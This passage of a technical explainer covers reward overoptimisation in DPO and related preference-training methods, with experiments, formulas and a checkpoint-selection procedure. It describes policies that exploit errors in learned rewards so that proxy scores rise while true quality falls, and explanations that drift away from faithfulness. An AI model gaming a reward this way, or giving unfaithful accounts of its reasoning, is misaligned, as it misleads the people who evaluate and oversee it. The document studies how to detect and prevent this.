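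They optimised the policy with reinforcement learning and also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. With both methods, quality rose and then fell, but reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same gain. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method but not different methods.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given KL divergence. The penalty worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

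Simple random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, 1 point above the mean in true quality. Higher-scoring responses are still better on average, but by half as much as their scores suggest. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, for example by growing as the policy moves towards unfamiliar text.

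### How it differs from overfitting

An overfitted model does well on its training pairs and worse on new pairs from the same source, so a trainer can detect overfitting with held-out pairs. An overoptimised policy may rank held-out pairs correctly and still write bad responses, because what it writes no longer resembles the responses in the pairs. In the spoon example, the policy might prefer explanations like A ("Electrons move freely in metals") to ones like B ("Steel is shiny and heavy") in every held-out pair, yet write "Free electrons make steel shiny, so it conducts" when asked to explain.

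Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe overoptimisation as a causal problem in which the policy produces responses whose results are not in the data. Labelling fresh responses from the policy reduces overoptimisation because it supplies some of those missing results. Overoptimisation and overfitting can occur together, especially when a model trains on the same pairs several times. But in DPO, quality often starts to decline during the first pass, before the model has seen any pair twice.

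### The 2024 experiments on DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured overoptimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − β · margin), so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once β · margin reaches 1. They first put Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters through SFT, then trained them on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They tried seven β values for each combination of model size and loss, 63 settings in total. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

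With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most runs with a small β, which permits a large KL divergence, peaked within the first quarter of a pass through the data. After that, their summaries got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The checkpoints were too far apart to locate the peaks precisely. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the pattern across many runs is more reliable than a comparison of any two checkpoints.

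At the same settings, the smallest models moved furthest from the reference model, wrote the poorest summaries and started to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower than DPO or SLiC did at the same β. This supports Azar and colleagues' theoretical case for IPO, although the same β sets a different target in each loss.

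The effect of size seems to differ from that in the RLHF experiments because in DPO one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In the RLHF experiments, the larger and smaller policies shared a reward model and reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

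Rafailov and colleagues saw similar declines with DPO and SLiC when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on dialogue. They lacked the computing resources to test models with more than 6.9 billion parameters.

### The curve of quality against KL divergence

Gao and colleagues had fitted a formula to their reinforcement learning results, and it also fits the DPO results well:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

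Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, R is the improvement over the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The slope of the curve, a − b − b log d, reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point, R = bd.

The table shows an invented curve with a = 10 and b = 4, measuring improvement in percentage points of win rate.

| KL divergence | d | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
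| 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 16.8 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 17.9 (peak) |
| 36 | 6 | 17.0 |
| 64 | 8 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 196 | 14 | −7.8 |

The top of the curve is quite flat, so stopping a little early loses little of the improvement. Whatever the values of a and b, a run that stops at half the peak's KL divergence achieves 95% of the largest possible improvement, and one that continues to twice the peak's KL divergence ends with 92%. The improvement falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

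The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The results therefore support a hump of roughly this shape, but not the logarithm in particular. The formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. It also can't predict the peak for a new dataset, because a and b come from finished runs.

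### Loss, accuracy, likelihood and length

Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a reliable guide to which models wrote good summaries. With DPO and SLiC, accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no correlation with the win rate. With IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Liu and colleagues found the same mismatch between accuracy and quality when they varied β.

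Validation loss has the same weakness. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also say that it tracks the quality of a model's output too loosely to be used to decide when to stop training.

Falling likelihood is also a poor signal for when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the fall in the log-probability of the preferred summaries, and the win rate again rose before it declined. They conclude that some fall in likelihood may be necessary for improvement. The plot shows only that the fall and the improvement occurred together, but a trainer who stopped when likelihood first fell would probably have stopped too early.

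In a test with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the length penalty from Park and colleagues changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but it did not prevent the decline at high KL divergences either, and may have made it worse. At low KL divergences, the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one, even though it won more often after a correction for length. In Park and colleagues' dialogue run, however, the penalty removed the decline over two passes, so its effect depends on the set-up.

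For each checkpoint, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the log-ratio of the model's own summaries they could predict from length alone. Length predicted much more of it for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more for runs with a small KL budget. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features. Length is the easiest of these to measure, but a small model trained on explanations might rely on technical terms in the same way.

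### Why bad text gains probability

The DPO loss does not constrain the probabilities of unseen responses, so many different policies have the same loss. RLHF's reward model can also be wrong about unseen text, but it is separate from the policy. In DPO, any error in the implicit reward is also an error in the policy's probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that generated three-symbol sequences from a three-symbol alphabet, which let them track all 27 possible sequences. After SFT on three sequences, they trained the network on a single preference pair using DPO, IPO or SLiC. With each method, a few sequences found in neither the SFT data nor the pair ended up with much of the probability. Repeated DPO runs gave different results, as one would expect if the loss does not determine where the probability goes. One pair is an extreme case, but real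 datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

They also offer an explanation for why small values of β are risky. *From r to Q* treats a language model as estimating the value of every possible next token, and the value of an unfinished response depends on all of these estimates. Suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The first has a value of 0, and the network wrongly gives the second, which never appears in the data, a value of 1. The combined value is

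β log [0.99 × exp(0/β) + 0.01 × exp(1/β)]

This is 0.02 when β is 1, 0.54 when β is 0.1 and 0.95 when β is 0.01. The token is rare, so the error hardly matters when β is large. When β is small, that one error determines almost the whole value, and training passes it back to the tokens that lead there. This explanation fits the results, but the paper does not test it separately from the simpler explanation that a small β permits larger changes.

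### Whether the KL penalty is too weak

Huang and colleagues argue that part of the problem comes from the objective that DPO inherits from RLHF. The error in a learned reward can grow as the policy moves away from the reference model's responses, and KL divergence doesn't limit that growth tightly enough, but chi-squared divergence does. Apart from constants, chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio. If training raises an explanation's probability from 0.001 to 0.2, that explanation adds about 1.06 to the KL divergence but 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the chi-squared average.

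Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), penalises both divergences. Write z for the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). DPO's loss uses log z for each response, and χPO replaces it with z + log z:

Loss = −average of log σ(β · [(z_w + log z_w) − (z_l + log z_l)])

The method also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. The added z has little effect on responses that become less likely, but it dominates for those that become much more likely. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make an explanation up to 22,000 times as likely as before. Under the combined penalty, it can make an explanation at most about 9 times as likely.

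The next table adapts an example from the paper to explanations. All the training pairs compare the two common explanations. The network can represent only two reward functions, which give the same rewards to the common explanations but differ on which of the rare ones is good. Training happens to select the wrong function. The last two columns give the resulting probabilities at a β of 0.1.

| Explanation | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
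|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, adequate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Common, poor | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare, misleading | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods learn the same wrong reward, but only DPO puts nearly all its probability where that reward is highest. It also lowers the probability of the adequate explanation, the best one in the data, from 0.50 to 0.06. Raising β to about 0.55 would help DPO here, bringing its average true reward to 0.34, close to χPO's. Huang and colleagues prove that the difference between the methods matters more as the rare explanations become rarer, and that in some cases no β lets DPO do as well as χPO.

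Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy. With a suitable β, the average reward falls short of the other policy's by at most

constant × √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of pairs and N is the number of policies the network can represent. C measures how well the data cover the other policy, and equals its average ratio to the reference model. A policy that always writes an explanation with a reference probability of 0.5 has a C of 2. If the reference probability is 0.05, C is 20, and matching that policy requires ten times as many pairs. For DPO, known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent, even when the target policy is well covered.

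The guarantee has several conditions:

- The reference model generated both responses in every pair.
- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.
- Implicit rewards stay within a fixed range.

The constant grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards, and the ideal β depends on quantities the trainer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give this kind of guarantee when preferences contain cycles.

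Pairs of explanations can easily break the first two conditions. Sampling five explanations from the reference model and pairing the best with the worst changes the distribution of responses in the data, and a program that always labels the higher-scoring explanation as preferred doesn't produce Bradley–Terry labels. The theorem's guarantee also applies only to the reward behind the labels, so it doesn't cover faithfulness if readers ranked the explanations.

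Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, in an experiment they call preliminary. The table gives win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
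| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO is clearly much harder to ruin, though it also declined between two and four passes at the larger β. The comparison at equal β favours it somewhat, because z + log z changes faster than log z, more than twice as fast for responses that have become more likely, and so restrains the policy more. Each method's best result is about the same, so a trainer who tunes β and stops DPO early may gain little from switching.

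### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the summary experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model. At a β of 0.01, most methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, though χPO did not. The methods that declined included DPO with a length penalty and DPO with an added SFT term, which is also the usual remedy for likelihood displacement.

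They trace the problem to how DPO restrains the policy. While margins are small, the loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) · average margin + (β²/8) · average squared margin

The last term discourages large changes, and it acts as a KL penalty if the responses come from the current policy. With fixed pairs, it restrains the policy only on old responses, and the policy's outputs resemble these less and less as training continues.

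IS-DPO, a proposed remedy, multiplies each pair's loss by z_w · z_l, which is large when both responses are still likely under the current policy. If a pair's log-ratios are −4 and −8, the weight is exp(−12), or about 0.000006, so the pair has almost no effect on training. With log-ratios of 1 and −3, which have the same margin, the weight is 0.14. A cap prevents very large weights. On summaries, the KL divergence of IS-DPO with a small β levelled off at about 30, without a test set being used to decide when to stop.

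The methods were harder to rank on dialogue, with a β of 0.05. The table shows win rates against the preferred responses in the data, according to two judges.

| Method | Reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with SFT term | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

χPO did worse than DPO according to GPT-4 here, but better on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback (6.9% against 5.8%). The judges disagreed most about the length penalty, which the reward model ranked second and GPT-4 ranked last. Someone who had used only the reward model to choose between DPO and the penalised version would have picked the one that GPT-4 liked 13 points less.

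Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, addresses χPO's assumption about where the pairs come from. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities a trainer can't look up. PEPO splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each one. It then favours responses to which all the resulting models give high probability. For example, if three models give an explanation probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, PEPO uses the 0.1 as its score, apart from a correction that puts the models on a common scale. An error that only one model has learned therefore has little influence.

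In the reported experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and also performed well with Yi-34B. The proof covers only a simplified case in which every prompt and response has its own adjustable probability. Exact sampling takes longer when the models PEPO combines disagree, so the practical version combines their probabilities token by token. The Yi-34B result suggests that PEPO works at that size, but it doesn't establish where DPO's quality would peak.

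### Choosing a checkpoint for explanations

The hump-shaped curve comes from experiments on summaries and dialogue, and none of these studies measured it on models explaining their own answers. The location of the peak may be quite different for explanations. Admoni and colleagues, who used β values above 5, probably kept their models too close to the reference model to reach it. A trainer therefore has to measure the curve for each new set of explanations:

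1. Set aside two groups of questions, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for the final test.
2. Run a sweep over β, with checkpoints from early in the first pass, for example after 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the pairs.
3. At each checkpoint, sample explanations for the first group of questions and estimate the KL divergence from them.
4. Score these explanations with measures that did not rank the training pairs.
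5. Plot the scores against the square root of the KL divergence, with the reference model at zero.
6. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence among those that score about as well as the best.
7. Report its score on the second group of questions.

The fourth step matters most. If LIME scores ranked the pairs, the trainer can test whether the explanations help an observer predict the original model's answers to related questions. If a reward model ranked them, the trainer needs different judges, preferably people, and a test of faithfulness. A score used for both training and selection could keep rising while quality falls, as the small reward model's score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

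The second group of questions corrects for luck in choosing a checkpoint. Suppose an observer predicts about 70% of answers correctly on 400 questions, so that each checkpoint's score has a standard error of 2.3 points. If eight checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will look 3.3 points better than it is, on average. The curve is usually flat near its peak, so choosing a slightly earlier checkpoint as a precaution sacrifices little quality. If no checkpoint clearly beats the reference model, the trainer should keep the reference model.

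KL divergence adds up over tokens, so it doubles if explanations become twice as long with the same average divergence per token. It also doesn't measure harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can greatly alter a model's behaviour. For example, replacing "shiny" with "metallic" in an explanation may add little KL divergence, but it could remove the only word that named the model's real reason.

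Faithfulness can decline without overoptimisation. If readers ranked the pairs, new readers may like each checkpoint more than the last while faithfulness falls from the first step. Training is then improving what the labels record, which is reader preference, so stopping early only limits the damage and the trainer needs different labels. If the new readers also start to prefer earlier checkpoints, training has overoptimised the policy even by the standard of its own labels, and an earlier checkpoint or a larger β is the right response.
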